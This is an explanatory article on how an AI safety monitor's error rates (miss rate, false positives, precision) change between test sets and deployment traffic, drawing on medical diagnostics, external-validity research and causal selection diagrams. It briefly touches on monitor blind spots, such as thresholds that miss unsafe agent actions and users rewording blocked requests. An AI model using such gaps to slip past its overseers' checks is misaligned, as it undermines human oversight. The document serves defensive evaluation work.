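# When a safety monitor's error rates hold on a different population of inputs

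## What is a safety monitor, and what do its error rates describe?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, will attempt almost any task a user types in, and a small share of those tasks are dangerous. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. This training sometimes fails, so many developers add a safety monitor, a separate classifier that scores each input or conversation and flags it when the score passes a threshold. A flag can block the reply, halt an automated task or send the conversation to a human reviewer. Some monitors check for users who want help causing harm, while others check for dangerous actions by the AI system itself. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) studies both kinds.

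Every monitor makes mistakes, and a careful developer measures how often before relying on one. Another language model often wrote much of the test set, but once in use, the monitor processes text from real people. Statisticians and medical researchers have long studied whether results from one group of people hold in another, and much of the theory for judging whether a monitor's measured error rates hold in use comes from their work.

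### Three kinds of monitor

While a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input instead of the text. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the 31st of 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B to identify conversations in which the model's output could have serious consequences. The monitored model already computes its activations in order to reply, so a probe adds very little computation. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use about a million times less computation than text-reading monitors of similar accuracy.

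A trained text classifier reads the words themselves and outputs a score for harm. Its developer builds it by training a language model further on labelled examples. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used two of these to monitor a model at the AI company Anthropic. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the reply as the model produces it, updating its score at every token so that the system can stop a harmful answer midway.

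A prompted language model needs no special training. The operator gives a general-purpose model the conversation and an instruction to judge it. Martin and Roger turn the judgment into a score in two ways. In the quick version, the model must answer 1 or 0, and the score is the probability of a 1 divided by the combined probability of both answers. In the slow version, the model reasons at length and then states a number from 0 to 100. Some prompted monitors return only a verdict, which leaves the operator no threshold to adjust. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared their probes with a classifier of this kind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The wording of the instruction is part of a prompted monitor and can affect its error rates. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) reports separate error rates for three styles of instruction, and some of them differ by more than ten percentage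 points.

Operators also chain monitors. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful second stage, which judges the request and the reply together. A harmful exchange that the probe lets through never reaches the second stage, so the useful error rates are those of the whole chain. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a monitor by the part of the conversation it sees, when it gives a score, and the function that produces the score. Changing any of these produces a different monitor with its own error rates.

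### The measures of error

If a monitor catches 85% of the harmful inputs and flags 1% of the harmless ones in a test set of 10,000, half of them harmful, it catches 4,250 harmful inputs and misses 750, and it flags 50 harmless inputs and passes 4,950.

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,250 | 50 | 4,300 |
| Not flagged | 750 | 4,950 | 5,700 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

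The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful inputs that the monitor does not flag, here 750 of 5,000, or 15%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it does flag, here 50 of 5,000, or 1%. Each rate uses only one column of the table, so adding more harmful inputs of the same sort would change neither. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, here 4,250 of 4,300, or 98.8%. It uses both columns, so it depends on the base rate, the share of all inputs that are harmful, which the tester fixed at 50%.

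*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the medical terms for these quantities. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is one minus the miss rate. Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate, and positive predictive value is precision.

The table describes a single threshold. Raising the threshold moves inputs from the top row to the second, which lowers the false-positive rate and raises the miss rate. Researchers summarise a monitor over all thresholds with the AUC, or AUROC, which is the area under a curve that plots the share of harmful inputs caught against the false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The AUC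 measures discrimination, which is how well the scores separate the two classes. It doesn't depend on a threshold, but an operator has to choose one, as Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, and a monitor with a high AUC can still miss harmful inputs at the chosen threshold. One of Gao's probes had an AUC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 cases containing an unsafe action at the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm budget.

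Calibration is a separate property of scores that are meant to be probabilities. A monitor is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the inputs it scores at 0.8 are harmful. Papers on monitors also use "calibrate" to mean choosing a threshold, but here it is used only in the first sense.

These measures can change a good deal depending on what they count. Gao gives the arithmetic for an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps, and its errors at different steps are independent, then it wrongly flags about 40% of harmless ten-step tasks. That figure would be lower if errors tended to occur together, so the rate per step does not by itself determine the rate per task.

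### One monitor at two base rates

Suppose the monitor in the table is now used on a chat service where 1 input in 10,000 is harmful, and both of its error rates stay the same. Out of a million inputs, 100 are harmful. The monitor flags 85 of these and misses 15. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless inputs, which makes 9,999 false alarms. The reviewers receive 10,084 flags, of which 85 are correct. Precision has fallen from 98.8% to 0.8% with no change in either error rate.

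The general relation is:

precision = (1 − miss rate) × base rate ÷ [(1 − miss rate) × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

When harm is rare, most flags are false positives unless the false-positive rate is very low. With the miss rate still at 15%, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 11,800 harmless inputs on this service if half of its flags were to be correct. This is one reason Kramár and colleagues weighted false positives on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses when they chose a threshold.

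A base rate of 1 in 10,000 is realistic for some kinds of content. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages to ChatGPT show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Here too, the rate depends on the unit, since the 0.01% of messages comes from about 0.07% of the users active in a given week. These are signs of distress rather than misuse, but the statistical difficulty is the same, and OpenAI compares it to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

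Benchmarks often don't match the base rate in deployment. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets so that half of each consisted of high-stakes examples, a common practice because it gives stable estimates of both error rates from a modest number of inputs. However, precision measured on such a set depends on the balance its designers chose. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues leave out the F1 score, a popular average of precision and recall, and report the share of harmful transcripts caught at a fixed false-positive rate. Operators seldom know their true base rate accurately, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends that developers report precision over a range of plausible base rates.

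The flag rate, which is the share of all traffic that the monitor flags, can be measured without labels. In the example it is 1.0084%, very close to the false-positive rate of 1%, because nearly all the traffic is harmless. The two rates can never differ by more than the base rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a flag rate of 0.05% on production traffic. If harm is rare, this figure puts a useful upper limit on false alarms, but it gives almost no information about misses.

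### Why developers test on generated text

The ideal test set would be a large, carefully labeled random sample of real traffic. But if 1 in 10,000 inputs is harmful, a developer would have to label about ten million inputs to find 1,000 harmful examples. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) gives the limited supply of real harmful data as a reason for using generated text.

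Real conversations are also private. Kramár and colleagues used traffic from Google's products after removing personal information. Sharma and colleagues collected their harmless text from outside contractors instead of using production data. Real examples of harmful text may contain working instructions for a weapon, or material that is illegal to possess. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for Polish, avoided producing or storing any real illegal material by having a language model write short prompts in the style of an attack.

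Developers also generate text because it gives them control over the examples. Sharma and colleagues start from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted topics. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is not. A language model without refusal training then writes requests across all the categories, along with harmful and harmless replies. A second model filters out accidental refusals. Further steps translate the results, paraphrase them, or add jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get past a model's safeguards. Each text is generated with an intended label, and when a new threat appears, the developer can edit the list and generate more examples.

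The drawback of generated inputs is that they reflect the generator's instructions and tendencies. When McKenzie and colleagues first asked GPT-4o for high- and low-stakes examples, the examples relied on particular words to signal the stakes. They switched to a longer procedure, in which GPT-4o first invented situations and then wrote requests in varied tones, lengths and languages, and they discarded the ambiguous cases. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) notes more generally that generated prompts tend to look too clean, and that a classifier can learn to recognize generated text instead of learning the safety policy.

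A test set can be unrepresentative even if people wrote its text. Most of the test sets that McKenzie and colleagues used contain text by real people, but GPT-4o labeled it. These sets also lack the ambiguous cases, on which a monitor is most likely to err. OpenAI picks test conversations because its models are likely to fail on them, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic.

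### A rate belongs to a monitor, a threshold and a population

The base-rate example held both error rates fixed, as medical textbooks often recommend. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes, with only the predictive values changing with prevalence, though it concedes that there are exceptions. Usher-Smith and colleagues argue that the exceptions are the usual case, because of what they call the spectrum effect. Most diseases come in degrees, and tests err most often on people near the boundary between sick and well. The same test will therefore produce more errors in a group with many borderline people than in a group of clear cases.

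Their hypothetical example is a test for bacterial infection. A study that compares patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopaedic clinic finds sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. A study in the general population finds 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. For a family doctor whose patients have a 10% chance of infection, a positive result means a 78% probability of infection using the first study's figures and 50% using the second's. The doctor would therefore overestimate the probability by using the first study's figures, even with the correct base rate.

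A monitor's false-positive rate can change from one set of harmless inputs to another. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of harmless prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection that also came from real users. The false-positive rate is an average over many sorts of harmless input, some of which look much more like attacks than others. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, at a 2% attack rate, one detector of hijacked AI agents had a precision of 11.7% against ordinary harmless cases and 3.9% against harmless cases that resembled attacks.

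Quoting a miss rate properly therefore requires naming the monitor, the threshold and the population of inputs. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) similarly concludes that a study in medicine shows how a model performed in one place at one time, and that good performance there does not justify a general claim that the model is valid. The paper adds that calibration usually worsens more than discrimination when the setting changes. Monitors pose a further complication because their two error rates often come from different populations. Karne, for example, measured false positives on WildChat and misses on benchmarks of harmful requests.

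A few symbols make the problem exact.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X | the input |
| Y | its true label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless |
| M | the monitor's score; the monitor flags the input when M is above the threshold τ |
| Z | measured features of the input, such as its language, length or topic |
| S | the difference between the two populations, for example in who wrote the inputs |
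| P | the source population, on which the developer validated the monitor |
| P* | the target population, which the monitor meets in use |

A star marks any quantity that belongs to the target, and a vertical bar means "given". In the source, the miss rate is P(M ≤ τ | Y = 1) and the false-positive rate is P(M > τ | Y = 0). The operator wants to know the same rates in the target, P*(M ≤ τ | Y = 1) and P*(M > τ | Y = 0).

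The error rates carry over unchanged if harmful inputs score above the threshold as often in the target population as in the source, and if the same is true of harmless inputs. Under that assumption, which the base-rate example made, the operator needs only the new base rate to work out precision.

If the overall error rate changes, the operator can sometimes recalculate it. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of harmful inputs in English and 40% in other languages. Its overall miss rate is 8.5% when 90% of harmful inputs are in English and 22.5% when half are. An operator who trusts the two separate rates can compute the overall rate for a target population if they know the mix of languages among its harmful inputs, but that mix is hard to observe when nobody has labelled the inputs.

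If real users word their English requests in ways that the generator never produced, the 5% figure may itself be wrong, and reweighting by language will not correct it. The operator then needs to measure again on labelled inputs from the target population. If 1 input in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample would need about a million inputs to contain even 100 harmful ones.

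## What does research on external validity say about carrying results elsewhere?

Few operators can label a million inputs, so most have to judge how far the developer's figures apply to their own traffic. Researchers in education and the social sciences have long faced a similar problem, which they call external validity. A teaching method that raised scores in one school may fail in the next, and nobody can run the experiment in every school.

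### From one school to another

Campbell and Stanley's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963) distinguishes internal from external validity. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference to the people in the study, while external validity concerns which other populations, settings, versions of the treatment and outcome measures the effect would hold for.

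Campbell and Stanley describe several threats to external validity. One is selection. If nine school systems turn a researcher down and a tenth agrees, the tenth probably has higher morale and is more eager to improve than average, and the method may work only in schools like it. Another threat is testing people beforehand. Viewers who have just answered a hundred questions about antisemitism may respond differently to a film against prejudice. Campbell and Stanley took this threat seriously even though the few published experiments had found either that pretesting made no difference or that it weakened the treatment's effect.

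Campbell and Stanley say that logic alone cannot settle whether a result generalises, because every generalisation goes beyond the cases observed and so depends on a guess about which differences matter. Researchers in education assume that a classroom's orientation in the earth's magnetic field has no effect on learning, but a researcher working with iron bars could not assume the same. Such guesses rest on a broader one, that the closer two events are in time, place and measured characteristics, the more they tend to follow the same laws. Campbell and Stanley call this the "stickiness" of nature. They therefore advise making an experiment as similar to the conditions of application as internal validity allows, though they concede that physics and chemistry advanced through artificial experiments that represented nothing outside the laboratory.

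The psychologist Lee Cronbach later divided every study into units, treatments, observations and settings. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) give a simplified account of his scheme in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*. It distinguishes the cases a researcher studied, the wider domain the researcher asked about, and cases of a kind that nobody observed. Suppose a monitor misses 15% of 5,000 harmful inputs drawn at random from everything a generator would write. The sampling error is then about one percentage point either way. That margin applies when generalizing from the test set to the generator's whole output, but not to requests from real users. A larger test set from the same generator would not fix this.

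*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) quotes a narrower definition by the economist Charles Manski alongside Campbell and Stanley's older one. For Manski, an experiment has external validity if the treated group's outcomes have the same distribution as the outcomes in an actual programme, so the result must hold without adjustment. A monitor that misses more in some languages than in others fails this test when the mix of languages changes, even if its miss rate for each language still generalises in the broader sense. A report that a monitor's results "lack external validity" could therefore mean either that the overall rate has changed or that nothing measured in the source is useful in the target.

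### The four dimensions of a monitor's error rates

Political scientists now commonly call the four dimensions populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts, and some attach a formal assumption to each. All of this work concerns causal effects. A miss rate isn't one, since nobody assigns inputs to treatment and control groups, but the four dimensions have close counterparts in monitoring.

For a safety monitor, the population is the set of inputs. A developer might test the monitor on conversations from users who agreed to share them. Those users are like the tenth school system, because people planning something harmful are probably less willing to share their conversations, and those who do share them may write differently from those who don't.

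The monitored model, including its version, corresponds to the treatment in an experiment. If the developer trains the model further, the same sentence can produce different activations, and so a different score from an activation probe. A text classifier that reads only the user's request would still give the same score, but one that reads the model's replies would have different replies to score. In *Knowledge Decays*, Munger (2019) uses the term "temporal validity" for the more general problem that findings become less accurate as the thing studied changes. Munger writes about social science in the age of the internet, but developers also update their models often.

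The outcome corresponds to the label, which depends on the definition of harm. Suppose a monitor processes 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are clearly harmful, 100 are borderline and 9,800 are clearly harmless. It flags 95 of the harmful inputs, 40 of the borderline ones and 20 of the harmless ones. If the policy counts borderline inputs as harmless, the monitor's miss rate is 5% and its false-positive rate is about 0.6%. If the policy counts them as harmful, the miss rate is 32.5% and the false-positive rate is about 0.2%, even though the inputs and scores are the same. An operator who uses a developer's monitor under a stricter policy therefore can't assume that the developer's miss rate still applies.

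Context here means the conditions in which the monitor is used, which differ from a fixed test set because users can react to the monitor. A flag may block the reply, and a user who wants the answer can reword the request and try again. These later attempts are a population of inputs that the monitor helped create. Campbell and Stanley warned of a related problem in experiments, where people may respond to the experimental arrangements as well as to the treatment.

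A difference between populations is easier to deal with if the test set also varies in that respect. An operator with more Polish traffic than the test set had can give the Polish results more weight, but only if the developer tested the monitor in Polish. Differences in the model version or the definition of harm are usually hard to correct after the test, so the developer should ideally match both to the intended use beforehand.

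The operator also may not need an exact error rate. Social scientists distinguish between generalising the size of an effect and generalising only its direction, which requires weaker assumptions. Someone choosing between two monitors needs to know which one misses fewer harmful inputs in the target population, and that ranking can hold there even if both measured miss rates do not. But the operator can't use the ranking to estimate how many harmful requests will get through.

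### The spectrum effect

Diagnostic tests in medicine are a closer precedent than experiments on teaching, because a diagnostic test, like a monitor, sorts cases into two classes and makes two kinds of error. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) asked why many tests had been introduced with optimism and then proved worthless. They identified two main faults in the original evaluations. Some researchers had studied too narrow a range of sick and healthy people, which can make a test look better than it is. Others had let the test result influence the diagnosis used to judge the test, or had let the diagnosis influence how they read the test. Evaluations of monitors can have a version of this second fault. If the same language model labels the test set and serves as the monitor, its labels and its verdicts will share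 some mistakes, which the evaluation will count as correct answers.

The narrow range often comes from the way researchers recruit patients. In a case–control study, they collect people known to have the disease and, separately, people known not to have it. A medical textbook chapter, *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, warns that such studies tend to include people whose true condition is more clear-cut than in clinical practice. A developer who asks a generator for a batch of harmful requests and then for a batch of harmless ones follows much the same design. Because the developer chooses the label before the text is generated, the batches may never include the difficult cases, in which a reader would have to work out what the user wants. Some developers also remove the ambiguous examples that do appear.

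Tests err most on borderline cases, so leaving those cases out makes a test look more accurate. Usher-Smith and colleagues show by simulation how large this effect can be. Each simulated person has a true value for a continuous trait, such as blood glucose, and has the disease if that value is above a fixed cut-off. The test measures the trait with some error. In one population, the trait follows a single bell curve, 20% of people have the disease, and the test has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In another, 20% again have the disease, but the trait has two separate peaks and few people lie near the cut-off. Sensitivity is then 98% and specificity 99%. In monitoring terms, the miss rate falls from 15% to 2% and the false-positive rate from 5% to 1%, with no change in the base rate.

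The size of the effect in real studies is less certain. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* covers 487 evaluations from 31 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of other studies). It measures accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in sick people divided by the odds in healthy people. Studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls gave ratios 4.9 times as high as other studies did, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3, so the data are also compatible with no inflation. A monitor with a measured miss rate of 15% and a false-positive rate of 1% would have a true miss rate of about 46% if its odds ratio were inflated by a factor of 4.9 and its false-positive rate stayed the same.

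### Do error rates depend on the base rate?

According to textbooks, a test's sensitivity and specificity do not depend on prevalence, the medical term for the base rate. The arithmetic behind this claim is correct, but doctors make an empirical claim when they treat both figures as fixed properties of the test that apply in any clinic. They are then assuming that sick people in a clinic with high prevalence resemble those in a clinic with low prevalence, and that the healthy people in the two clinics also resemble each other.

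Medical researchers have checked this by reanalyzing 23 meta-analyses, each of which pooled studies of one test, in work cited by Usher-Smith and colleagues. Prevalence in the 416 studies ranged from 0.1% to 98%. The researchers modeled how sensitivity and specificity varied with prevalence for each test, and found a statistically significant association with at least one of them for 8 of the 23 tests. Specificity was lower where prevalence was higher, by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each additional point of prevalence, while sensitivity showed no consistent trend. Between the lowest and highest prevalence for a single test, estimated sensitivity or specificity changed by 0 to 40 percentage points.

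One of the largest changes was for a CT scan for blood clots in the lungs. As prevalence rose from 25% to 82%, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and specificity fell from 97% to 58%. If 30% of a doctor's patients have a clot, error rates from a setting with similar prevalence imply that a patient with a positive scan has an 89% chance of having one. Error rates from a setting where 57% of patients had clots would make that chance appear to be only 73%.

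A later analysis of 6,909 studies found that sensitivity tended to rise with prevalence, while specificity tended to fall. In the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence, the odds of detecting a sick person were 1.47 times those in the quarter with the lowest, and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. By that ratio, a test with 90% specificity at low prevalence would have about 81% at high prevalence.

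When error rates vary with prevalence, the cause is more likely to be something that affects both than prevalence itself. A specialist clinic, for example, sees patients whose symptoms already worried another doctor, so more of them are sick, the sick ones are sicker, and even the healthy ones have suspicious symptoms. Something similar could happen with monitors. A tool for security researchers will probably receive more requests for attack code than a homework helper, and its harmless requests will also look more like attacks.

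Errors in the diagnosis used as the standard can also produce an association between prevalence and measured accuracy. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, by Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, lists this "imperfect gold standard bias" among five main biases in such studies. The effect can be large when the condition is rare. Suppose labellers wrongly mark 1% of harmless inputs as harmful and make no other mistakes, and a monitor has a true miss rate of 15% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If the monitor's errors are unrelated to the labellers', its measured miss rate is about 16% when half of the inputs are harmful. When 1 input in 100 is harmful, about half of the inputs labelled harmful are actually harmless. The monitor correctly passes nearly all of those, but they count as misses, so its measured miss rate rises to about 57%.

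An operator cannot use the medical trends to correct the error rates of a monitor tested at a base rate of 50% and used at 1 in 10,000. Both analyses left out case–control studies, because the designers of those studies choose the proportion of sick people. The designers of a balanced benchmark likewise choose its 50% base rate, which has no connection with how difficult the examples are. The mechanism behind the medical trends implies that an operator needs to know how many of the harmful and harmless inputs lie near the boundary between them, which cannot be worked out from the base rate alone.

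### Threats and licensing assumptions

Pearl and Bareinboim, who work on the mathematics of causation, complain that writers on external validity mostly list "threats", meaning explanations of what can go wrong when a result moves from one population to another. These writers seldom state "licensing assumptions", the formal conditions under which the result does carry over. Pearl and Bareinboim suggest that threats are safer to publish, because warning of dangers seems prudent while stating an assumption invites readers to think of ways it could fail. Threats can also be written in plain English, but assumptions require a formal language for describing how populations differ.

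Published work in political science gives the complaint some support. Only 11% of the experimental studies that the *American Political Science Review* published from 2015 to 2019 contained a formal analysis of external validity in the main text, and none of the studies discussed the conditions under which generalising would be credible.

For a monitor, "error rates may differ for users who write in other languages" is a threat. It is almost certainly true, but the operator can't calculate a new error rate from it. "Within each language, the monitor misses the same share of harmful inputs in the target as in the source" is a licensing assumption. It could be false, but if it is true, the operator can calculate the new miss rate by measuring how the target's harmful inputs are divided among languages. Some medical statisticians now state assumptions of this kind. *Interpretable meta-analysis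 of model or marker performance* (Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives two under which earlier studies determine a test's sensitivity in a new population: people with the same measured characteristics have the same chance of disease in the studies and in the new population, and every combination of characteristics in the new population could also occur in at least one of the studies.

Lists of threats are still useful. A licensing assumption only helps if somebody can defend it, and a developer who has not yet released a product knows little about what its users will type, so any causal diagram drawn at that stage would be largely guesswork. A list requires less knowledge and can still improve the test. For example, a developer can include several languages, conversation lengths and model versions and see whether the error rates change. Shadish and colleagues recommend this kind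 of deliberate variety where random sampling is impossible, though they concede that no statistical theory justifies formal generalisation from it. They also describe how scientists generalise in practice, for instance by ruling out differences that have no effect and by trusting estimates between the tested values more than estimates beyond them. By that standard, testing a monitor on conversations of 10 and 100 messages supports a claim about 50 messages better than a claim about 1,000.

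However, such a list is limited by current knowledge. Shadish and colleagues note that few scientists seriously considered bacteria as a cause of stomach ulcers, because they assumed that nothing could live in stomach acid. In 1982 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found bacteria in the stomachs of ulcer patients, and by 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health had concluded that these bacteria caused most peptic ulcers. Before 1982, researchers who controlled for every accepted explanation of ulcers would have missed the main cause.

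Lists of threats also rest on assumptions. Campbell and Stanley acknowledged that naming the factors that might limit a result means guessing that the others can be ignored. A developer who varies the language and length of the test inputs but uses only one version of the monitored model has assumed that the version makes no difference, even if nobody wrote this down. Researchers can use Pearl and Bareinboim's selection diagrams to write such assumptions down, so that others can dispute them and work out their consequences.

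## How do selection diagrams show whether a result carries over?

A selection diagram is a causal diagram with extra nodes that mark where two populations may differ. Researchers can apply fixed rules to the diagram to find out whether a result from one population holds in the other and, if it doesn't, whether they can recalculate it. The conclusions follow from the assumptions in the diagram, but the rules cannot show that those assumptions are true.

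### Reading a causal diagram

A causal diagram has a node for each variable, and an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. Each variable also has a mechanism, the process that sets its value. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, define a mechanism as a function whose inputs are the variables with arrows into the node, plus any unmeasured influences. If two variables share an unmeasured influence, they have a hidden common cause, and a two-headed arrow joins them. Wealth, for example, may affect both whether patients take a drug and whether they recover.

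Leaving out an arrow from one variable to another is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it rules out any direct effect, while an arrow allows an effect of any size.

Two variables can be associated even if neither affects the other. Researchers use a method called d-separation to work out from a diagram which variables must be independent. They trace every path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and check whether each one is blocked. Every path is built from three patterns.

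In a chain, A affects B and B affects C. Suppose a user's first language affects the monitor's score only by affecting the language of the request. First language then helps predict the score across all requests, but not among requests in English alone.

In a fork, B affects both A and C. If the topic of a request affects both its length and its score, long requests may score higher than short ones even though length has no effect on the score. Among requests on a single topic, the association between length and score disappears.

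In a collider, A and C both affect B. Here the pattern reverses, and fixing B creates an association between A and C. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this with two independent coin tosses. If someone reports that at least one coin landed tails, anyone who then sees heads on one coin knows that the other shows tails.

Looking only at cases with the same value of a variable is called conditioning on it.

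| Pattern | Diagram | A and C associated overall? | Associated after conditioning on B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | A → B → C | Yes | No |
| Fork | A ← B → C | Yes | No |
| Collider | A → B ← C | No | Usually yes |

A set of variables blocks a path if it includes the middle variable of a chain or fork on that path. The set also blocks a path that contains a collider if it includes neither the collider nor anything the collider affects. If the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given the set.

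### Marking where the populations differ

A selection diagram is a causal diagram with added selection nodes, written S. An arrow runs from S to a variable whenever the variable's mechanism might differ between the two populations, either in the function that determines the variable or in the unmeasured influences on it. Changing the value of S represents moving from the source population to the target.

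A researcher makes assumptions about what the populations share by leaving out arrows from S. An arrow from S to recovery allows the process of recovery to differ between two cities but doesn't require it to. Leaving the arrow out means assuming that the same process operates in both. Recovery rates could still differ, for instance if one city has older residents, but people of the same age who received the same treatment would have the same chance of recovering. A researcher who draws an arrow from S to every variable has made no such assumptions, and so can't transfer anything between the populations.

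### One set of figures, three answers

Pearl and Bareinboim's main example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results researchers want to apply in New York. The numbers here are invented. With the treatment, 70% of younger people and 40% of older people in the trial recover. Half of the people in Los Angeles are older, so the overall recovery rate there is 55%. In New York, 65% of people are older.

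If the cities differ only in age, S points only at age. The recovery rates for each age group then apply in New York, and the researcher reweights them by New York's age mix. The expected recovery rate in New York is 35% × 70% + 65% × 40%, or 50.5%.

Now suppose nobody recorded age, and the same figures describe language skill. In the trial, 70% of less fluent people and 40% of fluent people recover. Half of the people in Los Angeles are fluent, compared with 65% in New York. Fluency has no effect on recovery, but older people are more often fluent, and age affects recovery.

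The two cities may instead have the same age mix, with New Yorkers becoming fluent at a younger age. In that case S points at fluency, which does not affect recovery, so the recovery rate in New York is 55%, as in Los Angeles. Reweighting by fluency would introduce an error.

Alternatively, New York may have more fluent people because it has more older people. Suppose 80% of older people and 20% of younger people are fluent in both cities, and the treatment works for 30% of older people and 80% of younger ones. These rates reproduce the Los Angeles figures exactly, and they imply that 75% of New Yorkers are older and that 42.5% would recover. Pearl and Bareinboim say this case may require reweighting. Reweighting by fluency gives 50.5%, which corrects only part of the error, and a full correction needs people's ages, which nobody recorded.

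| Recorded variable | How the cities differ | Recovery rate with treatment in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Age mix | 50.5% |
| Fluency | Age at which people become fluent | 55% |
| Fluency | Age mix, unrecorded | 42.5% |

The trial results and the New York survey are identical in all three rows, and a larger trial would only make the same figures more precise. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that any joint distribution of treatment, outcome and third variable that fits the fluency diagram also fits the age diagram. To choose between the answers, a researcher has to know something about what causes what.

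### Deriving the transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim write P(y | do(x)) for the probability of outcome y if everyone received treatment x, which is what a randomised trial estimates. Here x and y do not stand for a monitor's input and label.

A result is directly transportable if it holds in the target without change, as when New Yorkers differ only in becoming fluent earlier. It is trivially transportable if the researcher can work it out from the target's ordinary records, without the trial. For example, if nothing affects both who takes the treatment and who recovers, the recovery rate among New Yorkers who chose the treatment gives the answer.

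Many useful cases fall between these two. They need data from both cities and depend on a property called S-admissibility. A set of measured variables Z is S-admissible if Z and the treatment together block every path from S to the outcome after the researcher deletes all arrows into the treatment. The researcher deletes these arrows because the trial assigns treatment at random, so nothing else influences who gets treated.

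In the age example, age is S-admissible because conditioning on it blocks the path S → age → recovery. If New Yorkers instead become fluent earlier, the path is S → fluency ← age → recovery. Fluency is a collider on this path, so the path is blocked unless we condition on fluency. Reweighting by fluency opens it, which causes an error. If S points at age but age is unrecorded, the path S → age → recovery is open and no measured variable lies on it, so there is no S-admissible set.

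When Z is S-admissible and the treatment does not affect it, the result in the target is:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

The derivation takes four steps:

1. Being in the target population means that S has its target value, s\*. So P\*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s\*).
2. Splitting the population into groups by Z and adding them up gives Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s\*) P(z | do(x), s\*).
3. Because Z is S-admissible, the outcome within each group does not depend on S. The first factor becomes P(y | do(x), z), which the trial estimates.
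4. Because the treatment does not affect Z, the second factor becomes P(z | s\*), which is P\*(z), the mix of groups in the target.

The formula needs overlap between the populations. If the trial included nobody over 80, it gives no recovery rate for New Yorkers over 80.

The fourth step fails if the treatment changes Z, for example, when Z is a biological marker through which a drug acts. Pearl and Bareinboim show that if S points only at the marker and no hidden cause affects both who takes the drug and the marker, the right weights are P\*(z | x), the distribution of the marker among people in the target population who took the drug.

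### A diagram that rules out transport

Some diagrams allow no transport formula. The smallest such diagram has a treatment that affects recovery, a hidden common cause of both, and an arrow from S to recovery. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, prove that transport is impossible for this diagram by constructing two models that match on all the available data but give different answers.

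Suppose half of all people have a hidden trait, and exactly those people choose to take a drug. In Los Angeles, people recover if they have the drug or the trait, but not both. In one model of New York, people recover if they have both or neither. In the other, everyone recovers.

Both models predict the same results for Los Angeles, including any trial there. They also predict the same ordinary records from New York, where everyone has either both the drug and the trait or neither, and so everyone recovers. But if doctors gave the drug to every New Yorker, half would recover under one model and all would under the other. The Los Angeles trial includes people with just the drug or just the trait, who are missing from New York's records, but recovery may work differently in New York, so the trial's results may not apply there.

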